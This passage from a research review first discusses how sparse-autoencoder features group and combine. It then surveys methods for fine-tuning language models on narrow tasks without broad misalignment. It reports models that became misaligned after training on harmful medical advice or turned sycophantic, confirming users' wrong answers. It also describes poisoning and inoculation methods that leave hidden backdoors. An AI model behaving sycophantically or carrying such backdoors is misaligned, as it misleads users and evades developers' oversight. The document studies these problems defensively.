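Dalili and Mahdavi train an SAE whose basic unit is a group of directions. They limit how many groups can be active at once and replace the usual penalty on each separate activation with one that discourages a group from using more directions than its feature needs. On GPT-2 Small, one group of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons, whereas Engels and colleagues had found 35 separate latents for days, months and years in a standard SAE. The new design also reduced absorption on a test that uses words' first letters,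 from 37.2 to 6.6 percent on GPT-2 and from 24.0 to 18.3 percent on Mistral-7B. The results support Clarke's view that some latents need to be interpreted together, though here the grouping happens during training. But finding a group doesn't explain how the values inside it are arranged, and Dalili and Mahdavi still relied partly on inspecting the group by hand.

Bhalla and colleagues give some support for clustering latents by joint firing when only an ordinary SAE is available. They took three latents each for colors, days and temperature, and compared ways of sorting them back into those three groups. Measures based on which latents fire together worked better than comparing the latents' directions, the method Engels and colleagues had used. But Bhalla and colleagues warn that raw joint firing also links concepts that merely tend to appear in the same text.

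Leask and colleagues used a second SAE to split single latents into parts, which further complicates the choice of unit. A missing space might therefore have its own latent in one SAE and be part of several day latents in another SAE of the same model.

#### Direct tests of combination

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested composition with phrases such as "yellow shovel". If latents combine simply, adding "yellow" should switch on some new latents and leave those for "shovel" active. They built 200 sequences, adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents fired on the noun each time.

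Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share rose with each adjective. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Absorption probably isn't the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same trend. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the latents that switched off had been active earlier in the model, so the information may have been present even though the latent was inactive.

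These results make the "of" cluster, whose hub stays active throughout, look like an exception, as Clarke's later comment suggests. But Bolik and colleagues, unlike Clarke, counted a latent as active at any strength above zero, so some of the losses could be weak latents that Clarke's cutoff for GPT-2 would have ignored.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* comes closest to the causal test that Clarke's study lacks. Steering two latents at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, as one would hope for a hub and a spoke. But individual latents also changed concepts they weren't supposed to affect, so additive effects don't show that each latent is a clean part of a larger meaning. For the days cluster, the equivalent experiment would be to take a "Friday" with a leading space, turn the hub up and the day latent down to their levels without the space, and check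 whether GPT-2 continues the text as if the space were missing.

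## Training a model on one task without making it misaligned elsewhere

Ariana Azarbal and colleagues use the term selective generalization for training that extends a model's wanted traits, but not its unwanted ones, beyond the training examples. They compared existing methods in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Clarke shares first authorship with Azarbal, Jorio Cocola and Cailley Factor, and Alex Cloud is the fifth author.

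Developers could try to avoid risky training data, but some of it is useful. The post's example is documents about safety research and AI oversight, which might make a model better at safety work. Anthropic had noted that training on such data made its Claude 4 models less aligned.

### What counts as success

A successful method produces a model that does the training task well on new examples, improves at related tasks outside the training data, and stays aligned on inputs outside the training data. A model that learned nothing would score perfectly on alignment, so that score means little without the other two. The plots show task skill and wider capability together on one axis and alignment on the other.

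Clarke and his coauthors assumed that developers wouldn't have well-behaved examples for every situation. If they did, they could simply train on those as well. Each method could therefore use only a small set of proxy alignment data, which was less than 25 percent the size of the training data and didn't cover all the situations where misalignment might appear.

### The methods

The simplest method, mixed fine-tuning, adds the proxy data A to the task data T and trains on both:

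L = L_CE(T ∪ A)

Training tries to make L small, and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the examples. A variant gives the proxy data its own weight, λ:

L = L_CE(T) + λ L_CE(A)

The post counts these as one method, for a total of seven, while its appendix describes them separately and so has eight.

The KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the original one. For each proxy example x, it looks at the probabilities that both models give to every possible next token y:

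L = L_CE(T) + β · average over x in A of Σ_y p_tuned(y|x) ln [p_tuned(y|x) / p_original(y|x)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets its weight. If only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the original probabilities had been 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence would be about 1.18 nats. The penalty is therefore largest when fine-tuning makes something likely that the original model almost never produced.

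With mixed fine-tuning, if the same example continues with the first token, the original model's cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the loss reaches zero only when that token has a probability of 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the model toward the exact wording of the proxy examples, even if its behavior was already good. The KL penalty, by contrast, is zero as long as the model's probabilities don't change.

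Gradient projection instead changes each update to the weights. Let g_T be the gradient of the loss on the task data and g_A the gradient of the loss on the proxy data. The method removes the part of g_T that lies along g_A:

g = g_T − (g_T · g_A / ‖g_A‖²) g_A

In a model with two weights, suppose g_T is (3, 4) and g_A is (0, 2). The formula removes (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0), so the update changes only the first weight. For a small step, this has almost no effect on the proxy loss. The formula removes the shared part even when the two gradients agree, which gives up some updates that would have lowered both losses.

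Clarke and his coauthors also tested four other methods. Two build on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

- A representation constraint penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on the proxy data, at every layer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt, relative to the original model's preferences.
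- Safe LoRA projects the weight changes onto directions derived from the difference between an aligned model and its base version.
- O-LoRA learns the task and the alignment data in separate sets of added weights, which it tries to keep at right angles to each other.

The post does not test gradient routing, which Clarke worked on at SPAR, but suggests trying it next. For example, task data could change the original weights while alignment data changes only the added ones.

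### Bad medical advice

In the first experiment, the authors fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice. They wanted the model to give such advice but stay aligned on every other subject. This stands in for a more realistic problem, in which a behavior is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere. The post's example is a model that manages workers and might benefit from a little power-seeking in that role.

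The proxy data consisted of about 300 examples meant to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored the answers from 0 to 100. Any answer below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower than that.

Mixing in the HHH examples slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO offered the best trade-offs, though neither method removed the trade-off entirely. Longer training further improved the trade-off for the KL penalty. Safe LoRA did worse, though developers can apply it after training. O-LoRA did so poorly that the plots omit it. Results for each method varied little from run to run.

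A commenter on the post asked how well-behaved examples could make a model less aligned. The commenter was also surprised by the gap between the KL penalty and mixing, which should have similar effects if the original model wrote the proxy answers. The authors replied that they had taken the answers from a dataset of paired answers, in which some of the preferred answers were better than the alternative but not well aligned themselves. They agreed that repeating the test with answers from the original model would be valuable.

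This makes the comparison less clear, because mixed fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce flawed answers, while the KL penalty used the same text only to penalize changes in the model's probabilities. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty works better with poor proxy data, but it doesn't show that mixing fails with good data. According to the post's appendix, mixing worked better when the safety dataset was more diverse.

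### Sycophancy from correct answers

The second experiment is closer to what a developer might do by accident, because none of the training examples were wrong. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters on finding greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed a correct answer and asked the model to confirm it. A user might say that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and the model would agree. A model could fit these confirmation examples equally well by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with everything.

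The model seems to have learned both some math skill and some sycophancy. It improved at the training task and at finding remainders, which the examples never mention but which are part of the usual method for finding a greatest common divisor. It also became more sycophantic, measured by how often it confirmed a user's wrong answer even though it could give the right one when asked directly. Sycophancy rose on other math questions and, to a lesser degree, on questions about capital cities and medicine.

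The proxy data were examples of the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection had the best position on the plot, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. But this ranking is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals were wide, with six training runs per method, and even plain fine-tuning gave quite different results from run to run. The post's summary that the KL penalty "outperforms more sophisticated methods" is too strong, since DPO shared the lead in the first experiment and gradient projection may have been better in the second.

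The authors acknowledge that a careful reader could spot the bias in both datasets. As an example of data that looked harmless, they cited Cocola's earlier finding that a model trained on risky economic decisions came to prefer conspiracy media. A commenter objected that a preference for contrarian media wasn't surprising, because the training data covered risk-taking in general and favored choices that go against conventional wisdom. The objection seems fair, and if it is, the post has little evidence about data with subtle flaws, the case that would worry developers most.

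### A toy model with colored points

The type of proxy data also mattered in the second experiment. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic, and examples on more distant subjects didn't help. To study this more carefully, the authors built a task in which the Gemma model had to name a color.

Each input was a point on a square and a trigger from one of seven categories: objects, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions, actions, foods and random strings. For the six categories of words, the right color was orange or green, depending on where the point was. For random strings it was green or blue. The model learned this perfectly, including for points and triggers it hadn't seen.

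The researchers then fine-tuned the model on nine positive-emotion words, each with 20 points, and changed the colors to blue for the upper half of the square and orange for the lower half. The model learned the change, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero, which they describe as catastrophic forgetting. If the model had simply forgotten the old rule and guessed among three colors, it would have been right about a third of the time, so it more likely applied the new rule everywhere.

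Adding 20 examples with a single trigger from another category usually taught the model the right colors for that trigger and nothing more. With five triggers from one category, accuracy improved across that category and, when the triggers were objects, foods, actions or animals, in other categories too. Accuracy on negative emotions improved slowly, and adding examples of them rarely helped other categories. A single random string, however, recovered much of the accuracy on unseen random strings.

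The toy model suggests that proxy data helps most with inputs similar to itself, and that inputs similar to the new task, such as negative emotions, are the hardest to protect. The result for random strings is less clear because they had a different color rule from the start, which alone might have made them easier to separate. Five triggers add 100 examples to the 180 in the task data. That is well above the 25 percent limit in the main experiments, so the toy model doesn't show that a small proxy set would produce the same spread.

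### Why narrow training needs a penalty

In an independent experiment on bad medical advice, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found a larger advantage for the KL penalty. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40 percent of the time and bad medical advice about 60 percent of the time. With a KL penalty on advice in other subjects, it gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work, because the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with less than that it learned neither behavior well.

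When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the model became broadly misaligned again. The broadly misaligned model fit the training data better than the narrowly misaligned one, and with smaller changes to the weights, even though the data contained only medical advice.

In the comments, one of the researchers suggested a possible explanation that still needed testing. A narrowly misaligned model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and cross-entropy loss penalizes occasional mistakes heavily. Suppose a broadly misaligned model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11. A narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 95 percent of the medical questions, but only 0.05 on the other 5 percent, which it misclassifies as non-medical. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.905, but its average loss is about 0.20.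 The later paper version, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, reports that different fine-tuned models converge on the same internal direction for general misalignment.

### Whether mixing works after all

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defenses for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets. The table gives the results for medical advice, as percentages of answers from one run each. A good defense lowers the first column without lowering the second, since the aim is again to let the model learn the narrow task.

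| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 11.2 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.5 |
| Mixing in random safe data | 4.4 | 52.0 | 13.3 |
| Mixing in selected safe data | 1.5 | 52.4 | 10.6 |

The safe data was 5 percent of the training set, or about 270 examples, close to the number of HHH examples that Azarbal and colleagues used. Even randomly chosen safe data removed most of the general misalignment, most likely because it was better data, drawn from harmless requests on a wide range of subjects. The scoring may also have contributed, because Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, while a cutoff of 80 would include milder lapses.

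To select the best examples, they scored each safe answer by how much higher its loss was under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. Ignoring a small correction, an answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores (1.5 − 1.0)/1.0 = 0.5. A misaligned model would be unlikely to give a high-scoring answer, so training on these answers works against misalignment more directly. They also removed refusals, which scored highly but made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

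The KL penalty did worse here partly because they computed it on the task data, so it directly opposed learning the task. In an algebra exercise that swapped the meanings of symbols such as + and −, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty never got above 1 percent. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, the penalty did no harm. In Clarke's study, the penalty applies only to proxy data, so it should interfere less with learning the task.

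Superficial differences between datasets can also distort such tests. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect came largely from a difference in response length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. The HHH answers and the medical advice in Clarke's study came from different sources, so length or style might also have affected its results for mixing.

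### Inoculation

A newer group of methods supplies the unwanted trait during training so that the model learns less of it. Two groups, one including Azarbal, introduced one such method, inoculation prompting, in 2025. Developers add an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and remove it after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behavior, training changes the weights less to produce it. Kaczér and colleagues found only a modest benefit in their medical test, where general misalignment fell from 19.8 to 9.8 percent.

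The method depends on the model being able to follow the instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with a set of LoRA weights. They first train these weights on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then freeze them and attach them to the model while a second set learns the task. They discard the first set before release. This also works for traits that a prompt can't bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it.

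In nine setups, they compared their adapters with four older methods, including the KL penalty from Clarke's study. The KL penalty did worst overall, even though they picked the best of three strengths for each setup. The adapters offered the best trade-offs on average, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell how large the improvement was.

The KL penalty did so badly in these tests partly because they required some of the training to generalize. In one setup, the training data gave harmful advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French everywhere without becoming misaligned. A KL penalty on neutral data resists both changes, since switching to French also changes the model's probabilities. Riché and colleagues argue that tests of narrow misalignment favor methods that limit all generalization, which developers rarely want. This criticism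 applies to the medical experiment in Clarke's study, where the model was supposed to change on only one subject, but less to the sycophancy experiment, where math skill was supposed to spread and the KL penalty didn't perform best.

Inoculation can leave the unwanted trait behind as a backdoor that certain prompts still trigger, including some that merely resemble the inoculation prompt. The simplest adapters left fewer and weaker backdoors than inoculation prompting did, but they also retained less of the wanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace both problems to using the same inoculation prompt on every training example, and propose a version of inoculation that avoids this.

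Adding clean data doesn't reliably solve this problem either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor once developers add similar clean examples, because the model learns from the contrast to link the unwanted trait to whatever sets the poisoned examples apart.
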